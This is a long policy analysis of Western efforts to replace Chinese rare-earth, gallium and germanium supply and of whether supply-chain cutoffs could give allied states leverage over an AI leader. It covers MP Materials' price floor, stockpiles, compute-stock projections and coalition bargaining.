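Refineries produce oxides, which another plant must turn into metal and alloy before anyone can make a magnet. Few companies outside China can do this. One of them, Less Common Metals in Britain, now belongs to USA Rare Earth and is expected to build a plant at Lacq in France. In June 2026 the Pentagon conditionally agreed to lend $725 million to Energy Fuels, an American processor, to close what it called the most urgent gap in the defence supply chain.

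Magnet production is the stage of the rare-earth supply chain most concentrated in China. China made about half of the world's sintered magnets, the strongest kind, in 2005 and 94% in 2024. In 2025, MP Materials opened a plant in Texas and Neo Performance Materials opened one in Estonia. Announced projects would bring output outside China to about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035, including about 25,000 tonnes from the largest American projects. If North America accounts for a quarter of demand outside China, those American plants could meet about half of its needs. The United States, the AI leader, may therefore escape its dependence on Chinese magnets sooner than Japan or Europe, though it would still import many magnets inside finished motors and disk drives.

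### Gallium and germanium

China will probably lose its leverage over gallium supply before it loses its leverage over rare earths or germanium. Alcoa, an American aluminium company, has a gallium project in Western Australia with money from the Japanese, American and Australian governments. It was due to start in 2026 and is designed to produce 100 tonnes a year. In Greece, Metlen plans to begin production in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year in 2028.

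These two plants could replace nearly all of China's 2022 net gallium exports of 159 tonnes, about eight times what American companies use in a year. Teer calls such volumes modest, and they are modest next to world production of about 900 tonnes. But China uses most of its own gallium, so its customers only have to replace what it used to export. The main doubt concerns purity. The IEA warns that very high-purity refining and making gallium chips rely on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers.

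Germanium will take a few years longer. Korea Zinc and the US government are investing $7.4 billion in a smelter in Tennessee that will recover germanium and gallium along with zinc. Full construction starts in 2027 and commercial operation in 2029. Umicore in Belgium, which already refines germanium, has a project that the EU has designated as strategic, but it had received no state aid by the spring of 2026. Until these plants open, buyers will depend on recycling, Canada and whatever exports China allows.

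### Why high prices don't build refineries

On 17 November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The gap is a strong incentive to build refineries outside China, but today's price is little help to a lender trying to predict the price in 2032. A refinery takes years to build and longer to pay off, and China could close most of the gap within weeks by approving export licences.

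The IEA estimates that a rare-earth refinery costs about $200,000 for each tonne of yearly capacity. If the builder borrows that sum (K) at an interest rate r and repays it over n years, the yearly payment is

K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

At 10% over 20 years, this comes to about $23.50 for every kilogram the refinery sells. A government loan at 5% would cut it to about $16. Both figures average the cost across all the rare earths in the ore. In practice, sales of neodymium and praseodymium have to cover most of it, because cerium and lanthanum, which the same ore contains in large amounts, sell for very little.

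A Chinese refinery that has already paid for its equipment can keep selling as long as the price covers its chemicals, energy and wages. Those costs are also lower in China. Breaking down and dissolving the ore costs 2.5 to 10 times as much elsewhere. A price that a Chinese plant can survive can therefore bankrupt a new American one, as happened to Molycorp when prices collapsed after 2011.

People disagree about whether China drives down mineral prices on purpose. *Bipartisan Investigation Reveals How the CCP Manipulates the Critical Minerals Market* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, accuses it of predatory pricing. *Antidumping duties can blunt China's playbook*, an opinion article, describes a cycle in which Beijing restricts exports until Western projects look profitable and then floods the market as they near completion. The evidence of intent is thinner than these accounts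 suggest, since Chinese producers have so much spare capacity that prices could collapse without a plan. The motive hardly matters to a bank, which won't lend if a price collapse could ruin the borrower either way.

### The MP Materials agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a stake of about 15% that made the Pentagon the largest shareholder. It also guaranteed MP a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium over ten years and promised to buy the output of a new magnet plant.

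Each part of the agreement removes a different risk. The shares provide money before there is any revenue. The purchase commitment, known as an offtake agreement, breaks a deadlock that holds up many projects, in which lenders want to see committed customers and customers want to test the product before they commit. The price floor protects MP if China cuts prices. When the market price p is below the floor, the Pentagon pays the difference on the quantity Q that MP sells or stockpiles:

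payment = (110 − p) × Q

If MP produced 6,000 tonnes a year, the Pentagon would owe it $300 million annually at a market price of $60 a kilogram, and nothing at $110 or more.

The price floor has cost taxpayers little so far. MP recorded $8.1 million of price-protection income for the third quarter of 2026. If that covered 1,000 tonnes (an illustrative figure), the market price averaged about $102 a kilogram, roughly $8 below the floor. The guarantee gives MP revenue it can borrow against, and it will cost taxpayers a lot only if prices fall a long way.

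The price floor also means that China could not bankrupt MP by cutting prices. Each $10 cut in the price per kilogram would cost the Pentagon $60 million a year on those 6,000 tonnes, while Chinese refineries, which produce roughly 85,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, would lose about $850 million in annual revenue. This comparison makes the floor look a little better than it is, because much of the $850 million would stay in China as savings for magnet makers on raw material.

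A price war that MP survived could still bankrupt a dozen smaller projects without a guarantee, which is the best argument for a price floor that covers a whole industry. Japan has given Lynas similar protection. Its Japanese backers, JOGMEC and Sojitz, agreed in March 2026 to buy 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year until 2038 for at least $110 a kilogram. These buyers pay the higher price themselves, whereas the Pentagon makes up the difference under MP's agreement.

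American law will soon guarantee some demand as well. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon may no longer buy neodymium or samarium-cobalt magnets whose supply chains include stages in China. Teer expects the Pentagon to keep granting waivers until enough other magnets are available.

### Stockpiles

Stockpiles can't replace refining capacity, but they can keep manufacturers running through a short cutoff. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths and magnets for a net operating cost of about $200 million. That is far less than the damage from even a few weeks of idle car plants.

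The United States is planning the far larger Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of many critical minerals backed by a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports concern in the defence industry that the reserve will compete with manufacturers for scarce material. The concern is reasonable, since Japanese companies made the 2010 shortage worse in the same way. It makes more sense to fill a reserve while exports are flowing, but Teer thinks China keeps its export licences tight partly to prevent stockpiling.

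A one-year stockpile would easily have covered the magnet shortage of spring 2025, but not the American yttrium shortage, which has lasted about 19 months.

### What the allies are doing together

Most of these projects already combine several countries. Australian ore is refined in Malaysia with Japanese funding, and American companies have bought European metal-making expertise. The US government says it mobilised $30 billion in loans, investments and letters of interest between July 2025 and February 2026. Letters of interest are not binding, so the amount actually committed is smaller. The EU hoped to find €3 billion in 2026. The chief executive of Solvay, a Belgian chemical company that can refine all 17 rare earths, has said doing so in commercial quantities for European customers would be unprofitable without state support.

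Pax Silica, the American initiative that the Netherlands joined in June, is meant to coordinate the AI supply chain from minerals onwards. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state responsible for it, argues that only a strategy for the whole supply chain will end dependence on China, and says that China's controls have put America's allies "on alert" (Seth, 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*). A whole-chain approach fits the problem, because the shortage is more in separation and magnets than in ore. But the new capacity so far comes from individual deals like those with MP and Lynas, and Pax Silica seems to deserve little credit for it.

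Those deals also divide the allies. Japan has first claim on most of Lynas's heavy rare earths, and several American projects will serve American defence companies first. The United States, the EU and Japan have been negotiating joint measures that could include a common price floor. Without one, they may bid against one another for the same few hundred tonnes of dysprosium.

### Recycling and using less

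Recycling will help more in the future than it does now. The IEA estimates that it could reduce the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by 35% in 2050, but about 25 of those percentage points come from factory scrap, which is generated where magnets are made, mostly in China. Wind turbines and electric-car motors retired outside China should contain about 6,500 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2040, or 9% of expected demand there. Discarded electronics already contain about 50,000 tonnes, but the magnets are tiny and expensive to remove.

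Manufacturers can reduce their use of rare earths before new supplies become available. After 2010 Japan cut its total rare-earth demand by 30%. One method, grain boundary diffusion, coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it so that the metal seeps along the edges of the magnet's crystals. Magnets start to lose their strength at those edges, so a small amount there is as effective as a larger amount mixed throughout. Companies can also replace one heavy rare earth with a less scarce one, or redesign a motor so that it needs none. A server's cooling fan runs much cooler than a car motor, so data centres should find it easier than carmakers to do without dysprosium. These methods save heavy rare earths, but most do not ease the shortage of magnet plants.

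### How China tries to slow the alternatives

China has protected its lead in processing for much longer than it has restricted the minerals themselves. Since 2008 it has banned exports of several technologies for refining rare earths and making metals, alloys and magnets, and has restricted technology for separating gallium. The October 2025 controls added many types of equipment, required a licence for any other goods or services that an exporter knew would substantially help foreign rare-earth production, and forbade Chinese citizens to work on such projects abroad without permission. China has suspended these controls, but the older bans still apply.

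These limits hurt because the few equipment suppliers outside China are expensive and can take several years to deliver. The IEA lists separation cells, furnaces for casting alloys, electrolysis cells and magnet presses among the bottlenecks. Governments can guarantee prices quickly, but they can't shorten delivery times by much.

On 22 June 2026 China targeted companies building supply outside China, putting ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export control list. Chinese exporters may no longer sell them dual-use goods, and nobody in any country may supply them with such goods of Chinese origin. China also barred 46 American companies from its government contracts. The commerce ministry described the measures as a response to "malicious actions" by Washington, and *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) connects them to the Pentagon's decision to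 label leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military.

Khalid sees the retaliation as a plan to sabotage American independence in rare earths, and points out that the Pentagon had announced its loan to Energy Fuels four days earlier. The Pentagon's blacklist explains the timing at least as well. The choice of targets is stronger evidence for Khalid's view, since Beijing could have retaliated against any ten companies and picked the two most important to replacing its own exports. How much the retaliation delays those two depends on how much Chinese equipment they still had to buy.

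Ownership is another way to interfere. The United States has committed $230 million to Northern Minerals, an Australian rare-earth company. The Strategist's *How to win the battle for critical minerals* reports that Chinese investors have ignored Australian orders to sell their shares in the company and have instead bought more, and that this has affected the promised investment.

### A lasting weapon or an exaggerated threat

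Teer's paper for EUISS draws on interviews with 55 experts, officials and industry representatives. He concludes that American, Japanese and European efforts will not replace the volume or range of Chinese production within ten years, and that without bolder policies China's leverage will grow. He wants governments to finance new plants and protect them with a joint price floor, and later to shift the cost to buyers through tariffs and rules on where materials come from.

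David Kemp (2026), in C3 Solutions' *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, accepts that China's dominance is a security concern but thinks Washington exaggerates it. Kemp attributes that dominance mainly to specialisation, domestic industrial policy and the West's retreat from a polluting industry. Kemp argues that China will probably avoid using the minerals as a weapon, because doing so would sacrifice the benefits the industry was built to provide. Kemp also finds the evidence for predatory pricing weak, and notes that China's controls have mostly responded to restrictions by the United States and its allies.

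They disagree less about the facts than about what to count:

| | Teer | Kemp |
|---|---|---|
| Time | what matters is the decade or more needed to replace China | what matters is how long China would bear the cost of a cutoff |
| Quantity | replace most of what China supplies, across many materials | guard against a loss of access, and otherwise keep buying |
| Cost | $60 billion of investment is small beside the losses from a cutoff | subsidies and price floors make Americans give up cheap minerals |

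Teer relies on the IEA's estimate that full enforcement of the October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, including $1.5 trillion in Europe. That figure is much too high as a forecast, because it counts the whole price of every car, aircraft or server that contains a rare-earth magnet, and assumes that China refuses every licence and that nobody finds a way around the controls. But investing would still be justified if the true loss were only 1% of the estimate, because a single year's loss of $65 billion would exceed the $60 billion that the IEA thinks a full alternative supply chain would cost over ten years.

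Kemp's point about the cost to China holds for only some materials. Chinese magnet makers want to keep their foreign customers, and Beijing let most of that trade recover within months. But China would lose little revenue by withholding yttrium from the United States. Even if all 792 tonnes of rare-earth metals and compounds that China sent there in ten months before the controls had been yttrium oxide, they would have been worth only about $7 million at today's Chinese price. China can give up that much indefinitely, so self-interest will not lead it to end a narrow cutoff of a heavy element.

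Teer's prediction of growing leverage fails for gallium, where a couple of medium-sized plants can replace China's exports. It may soon fail for yttrium too, if Lynas keeps to its schedule. The Wall Street Journal's *China Overplayed Its Hand on Critical Minerals* (2026), an opinion article, calls China's leverage "increasingly perishable by the day." That is true of both metals, but it is a poor description of magnets. The following dates are rough estimates of when suppliers outside China could meet most of the demand there:

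| Material | Likely date | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2028–2030 | high-purity refining |
| Germanium | 2030–2032 | time to build smelters |
| Neodymium and praseodymium oxide | 2032–2035 | finance and equipment |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 2033–2037 | ore from outside China and Myanmar |
| Finished magnets | after 2035 | equipment, skills and too few projects |

The United States could beat some of these dates by two or three years if it kept its output for itself, but that would leave less for Japan and South Korea, where much of its electronics supply chain is.

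## Whether a supply cutoff would slow an AI leader

China's rare-earth controls had closed car plants by May 2025, but AI companies kept adding computing power at the usual pace. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China banned gallium sales to the United States at the end of 2024 and restricted heavy rare earths four months later, but neither measure visibly slowed this growth. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

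If Taiwan's chips were cut off, the United States would lose far more new AI computing power than China would, because it buys most of the AI chips that Taiwan makes. However, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American one.

### How soon AI companies would notice

The table gives rough estimates for a complete cutoff of each input.

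| Input | First effect on the supply of AI computing power | What delays the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and servers from Taiwan | one to three months | chips in transit and servers awaiting installation |
| Parts and servicing for lithography machines | a few months to a year and a half | spare parts and the factories' own engineers |
| New EUV machines | about a year | existing machines keep running |
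| Gallium and germanium | six months or more | scrap, stocks, rerouted imports and other types of laser |
| Rare earths | a year or more, if at all | data centres need little of them |

A cutoff of Taiwan's chips would matter most because nobody has spare capacity to replace them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that company leaders consistently name AI chip manufacturing as the bottleneck on growth. The dependence goes well beyond TSMC. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, so even a processor made in Arizona might have no server to go into.

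A chipmaker that stops receiving EUV machines loses only the ability to expand, and the effect is delayed. TSMC expects volume production at its second Arizona fab to begin about a year after machines arrive. Losing ASML's engineers and spare parts would reduce output sooner, particularly on EUV machines, which are harder to maintain than DUV ones.

Minerals are more likely to affect AI through chip factories than through data centres. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China. That share is a poor measure of the danger, because a factory can't quickly switch to another supplier's chemical. It first has to check that the new material doesn't ruin chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) therefore recommends testing second suppliers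 in advance and building mineral reserves, and predicts that this would reduce China's leverage dramatically. Both measures cost little compared with a new chip factory.

### Installed chips keep running

When chip deliveries stop, the leader keeps the computing power it already has, but that computing power stops growing. It shrinks only as chips wear out, and Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years.

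Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the total would now be about 46 million. Figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply 44 million as early as July, although they seem to include some data centres still under construction. For December 2026, 50 million is a reasonable round figure. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the American stock is about 36 million.

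If nothing interrupts supply, the American stock after t months will be

36 million × 2.5^(t/12)

If all shipments from Taiwan stopped today, but three months' worth of deliveries had already left the island, the American stock would rise to about 45 million and stay there. If only deliveries of new EUV machines stopped, chip output would keep growing for a year, as factories put the machines they already have into production, and then level off.

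| | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, in millions of H100-equivalents | 57 | 90 | 225 |
| No chips from Taiwan | 20% below trend | 50% below | 80% below |
| No new EUV machines | on trend | on trend | 23% below |

A leader that is 50% below trend after a year still has a quarter more computing power than it had on the day of the cutoff. Without the three months of deliveries, the shortfalls would be 37%, 60% and 84%. Arizona's output would reduce these shortfalls by only about three percentage points.

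The percentage shortfall depends on the stock's growth rate, not its size. After 12 months, the shortfall would be about 40% if the stock had been doubling every year and about 56% if it had been tripling. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the assumed growth factor of 2.5 a year is fairly cautious.

Chip wear hardly changes the result. When a stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, 84% of it is less than two years old. If every chip failed at exactly four years, the shortfall would grow by only one or two percentage points over the first two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out retirements for much the same reason. Wear would become a serious problem only if a cutoff lasted three years or more.

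The estimate probably understates the loss for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which have improved faster than raw speed. Those improvements come with new hardware, so a cutoff would stop them too. On the same assumptions, the leader's capacity to run agents would be 68% below trend after a year.

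### Better algorithms and chips from other uses

Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, by an Epoch AI estimate that appears in the EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. That is a 2.83-fold gain each year. Multiplied by 2.5-fold growth in hardware, it gives about sevenfold growth in effective computing power. After a cutoff, only the gain from algorithms continues, and the leader falls behind schedule by

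delay = (t − 3) × ln 2.5 ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 2.83) ≈ 0.47 × (t − 3) months

A six-month cutoff would therefore delay the leader by about a month and a half, a one-year cutoff by four months, and a two-year cutoff by ten. These estimates are probably too low, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If algorithms improved at half their usual rate, a one-year cutoff would delay the leader by almost seven months and a two-year cutoff by about 15.

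A leading laboratory could also take chips from other users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any given time. A laboratory that raised its share of the American stock from 10% to 25% would have 2.5 times as much computing power without any new chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so this increase would equal about eight months of growth at that rate. Smaller AI companies and other customers, including foreign ones who rent American chips, would have less computing power as a result.

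Taking factory capacity from phones and laptops would help less. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Most dies could therefore still be diverted to AI chips, but there would be little packaging or memory to go with them. The low share of dies does make the loss of new EUV machines less serious, because TSMC could give AI chips more of its output if packaging and memory makers expanded too. The 23% shortfall in the table is therefore close to a worst case.

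Investors would react long before the computing shortage became serious. Thornhill (2026) argues that a serious disruption to advanced chip supplies would halt the American AI investment boom. Companies with half-built data centres and large debts would be in trouble. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for what AI produces already seems to be growing much faster than supply, so companies with installed chips could raise their prices and might do well.

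A cutoff also wouldn't let China catch up in computing power soon, because its stock is much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, based on an exercise with American officials and companies, concluded that the countries best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips have the upper hand. In AI, the United States has that advantage for at least the first year or two because of the size of its installed stock.

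### What the leader can withhold

Washington can answer a supply cutoff with financial sanctions or by withdrawing military protection, but it can respond faster by shutting off the other state's access to American AI models, which it could do within hours. A halt in chip shipments would take about three months to have much effect on American AI.

A similar cutoff happened by accident in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis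 of US model licensing.

The order shows that the government has the legal power to cut off access and is willing to use it. But it was a response to cybersecurity concerns, so it doesn't prove that Washington would cut off an ally in a trade dispute. The order's weakness was that American customers lost the models too. A future order aimed at one country would do less damage at home if AI companies had by then learned to sort users by nationality.

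Access to AI models is becoming more valuable because the models can find and exploit software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but add that most successful intrusions still rely on basic security failings. For now, a state that lost access would be less safe but could still defend itself.

Cloud services create a broader dependence. Sim and colleagues report that Amazon and Microsoft together earn 70–80% of British cloud revenue, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. Cutting off a whole country's cloud services would stop hospitals and banks as well as AI projects. Threatening an ally with something so extreme isn't very credible, and doing it would give every other country a reason to leave American providers. A threat to restrict only the most advanced AI chips or models is much more credible.

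States that fear losing American models can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while leading American models completed 28.5. A state with its own data centres could therefore keep a useful but weaker substitute.

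States that fall back on freely downloadable Chinese models may not get better ones for much longer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop releasing its most powerful models this way. States without a leading AI company would then depend on Washington or Beijing for the newest models, and the copies they already had would soon be outdated.

Chips and rented computing power are the stronger tools against China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. That ratio would rise to twelve if Washington ended H200 sales and strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access. Beijing would risk that loss if it fully revived its rare-earth controls. The threat will weaken if Washington tightens those rules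 anyway.

### Becoming indispensable

Several proposals call for states that trail in AI to seek control of a chokepoint of their own. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has called for an "ASML strategy." Chatham House describes specialisation as one of four paths for middle powers, alongside aligning with a superpower, pooling resources with other states, and hedging between suppliers. It advises governments to concentrate on one or two niches where they are already strong and to block foreign takeovers of the companies in them. It cites DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, as a cautionary example.

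Sim and colleagues use three tests to decide which technologies deserve a government's attention: how dependent the country is on the technology, how much losing it would matter, and whether the government can realistically do anything about it. The last test is the most useful here because it rules out many tempting projects. For example, they think Britain should not try to build a national rival to Amazon's cloud.

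Specialising is sound industrial policy but an unreliable way to gain leverage over an AI leader. EUV took more than 20 years to get from research to mass production, and a government starting now may get its monopoly after the important decisions about AI have been made. Chatham House accepts that nobody knows which companies will hold a position like ASML's in the 2030s. For every country that finds a niche others can't replace, several will probably spend heavily on one that turns out to be replaceable.

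The Dutch experience also suggests that a monopoly alone doesn't give a country enough leverage. A country would have more leverage if its product used few American inputs and were a consumable. Chip factories can keep using their lithography machines for years but can't store photoresist for long, so Japan, the main source of photoresist, may be able to slow AI chip production faster than the Netherlands could, although Japan depends just as heavily on American protection.

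Chatham House's most practical suggestion is to trade a specialised product for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. An AI company would give up little by agreeing, since it wants customers anyway. But the June order shows that the US government can override a company's promise, so the guarantee would have to come from the government itself.

### What a joint threat would add

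*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the companies in the advanced AI chip supply chain are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It proposes that states that regulate frontier AI refuse chips to states that don't. This plan relies on American leadership, but a threat to cut off the United States would have to come from the other four alone.

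If Taiwan stopped supplying processors, a South Korean embargo on memory would do little further damage to AI accelerator production. Most accelerators need South Korean memory, but they also need Taiwanese processors, so Taiwan could stop most production by itself. Joint action does more additional damage when the countries sell competing products. For example, Samsung could eventually make some of the chips that TSMC withheld, unless South Korea joined the embargo.

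The main benefit of a coalition is that it makes a threatened cutoff more credible. Washington can impose tariffs on Taiwan alone at tolerable cost, but imposing them on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU at once would raise the price of almost everything in an American data centre. Each member would also feel less exposed politically. Chatham House similarly says that pooling resources lowers the risk that a superpower can isolate and coerce one member.

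Acting together protects members less well against losing access to AI models. Washington could cut off four countries almost as easily as one, though US companies would lose more sales. Military protection is also a problem, because Taiwan and South Korea face threats that the Netherlands doesn't. Washington could offer a separate security promise or tariff cut to the first member to leave. South Korea would have a commercial reason to accept, since Samsung could win orders from TSMC's customers.

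If each of the four coalition members had an 80% chance of holding firm, the chance that all four would is 41% (0.8⁴). If another member defected but Taiwan held out, the supply of AI chips would still be cut off. But Taiwan would face American retaliation with fewer partners, which would give it more reason to defect too. The coalition would probably break up this way long before Washington found substitutes.

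The allies may get more by bargaining over what the United States wants from them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States needs a coalition to match China's scale. The four could make further help conditional on fair treatment, for example by refusing new export controls or delaying investments in American factories. This threat would be much easier to believe because they would not have to stop any shipments.

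### What such a threat could demand

A demand is more likely to succeed if it is clear and easy to verify, and if Washington would give up little by granting it. A promise of 90 days' notice before the United States withdraws a model from an ally would meet these conditions, as would an exemption for ASML from some American export rules. A demand that American companies stop developing stronger models would meet none of these conditions.

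The delays calculated earlier show roughly how much a threat could achieve. Suppose that Washington cares about the date on which it reaches some level of AI, and values each month of delay equally. If complying with a demand would delay it by d months and a cutoff by x months, the earlier condition for giving in, C < q × L, becomes

d < q × x

The value of reaching that level of AI cancels out because it multiplies both sides. If a year's cutoff would set the leader back four to seven months and the chance of a cutoff (q) is 50%, the threat could enforce a delay of at most two to three and a half months. That might be enough for outside safety tests before a release, but it is far short of a year's pause. In practice, the cutoff would also damage the rest of the economy, which makes compliance more attractive, but q would probably be well below 50% for any ally of the United States.

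A demand on both AI leaders would be easier to accept than one on Washington alone. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic and others, that the United States can accept slowing its own development only if China slows down in parallel. The four supplier states also have some leverage over China through ASML's servicing, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. They could in principle tell both governments that supplies depend on their keeping to an agreed limit.

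*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests supporting such a limit with supply-chain checks, which would monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, processors, packaged chips and servers, as well as EUV machines. It treats a new chip factory as a greater long-term concern than a shipment of chips, since the factory can keep producing for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. But these checks would miss the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already installed. A government that broke the agreement could train new models on them for years, so inspectors would also need access to existing data centres.

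### A leader that expects a decisive advantage soon

All of these calculations depend on the leader still needing many new chips. It may not need them if AI systems can build their own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group says this isn't yet possible but may be near. Some American officials and companies believe it would give whoever achieves it first a decisive lead. Others, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, have described it as another step in AI's normal development.

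A leader in the first camp would be very hard to coerce. If it expected to reach that point within six months, a cutoff would delay it by only about six weeks. It might also assume that its new advantage would let it replace the missing supplies or force the holder to restore them. A threat could even encourage it to move faster, with less testing, before its chips ran short.

A short delay would still matter a great deal if the leader were only slightly ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a general belief that America's lead in AI is months rather than years. If China's models were only two months behind, a six-week delay could use up most of the lead, and Washington might give up a lot to avoid it. Taiwan is best placed to cause that delay, but doing so would give an advantage to the Chinese government, which wants to absorb Taiwan. The Netherlands has less to fear from China,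 but cutting off new EUV machines would take about a year to slow American AI.

If AI develops gradually, a cutoff has time to take effect, and the leader has to worry about being 80% below trend after two years. The supplier states' leverage is therefore greatest while the leader expects a long competition. Once the leader believes victory is a few months away, even losing every chip from Taiwan would probably come too late to change its plans.
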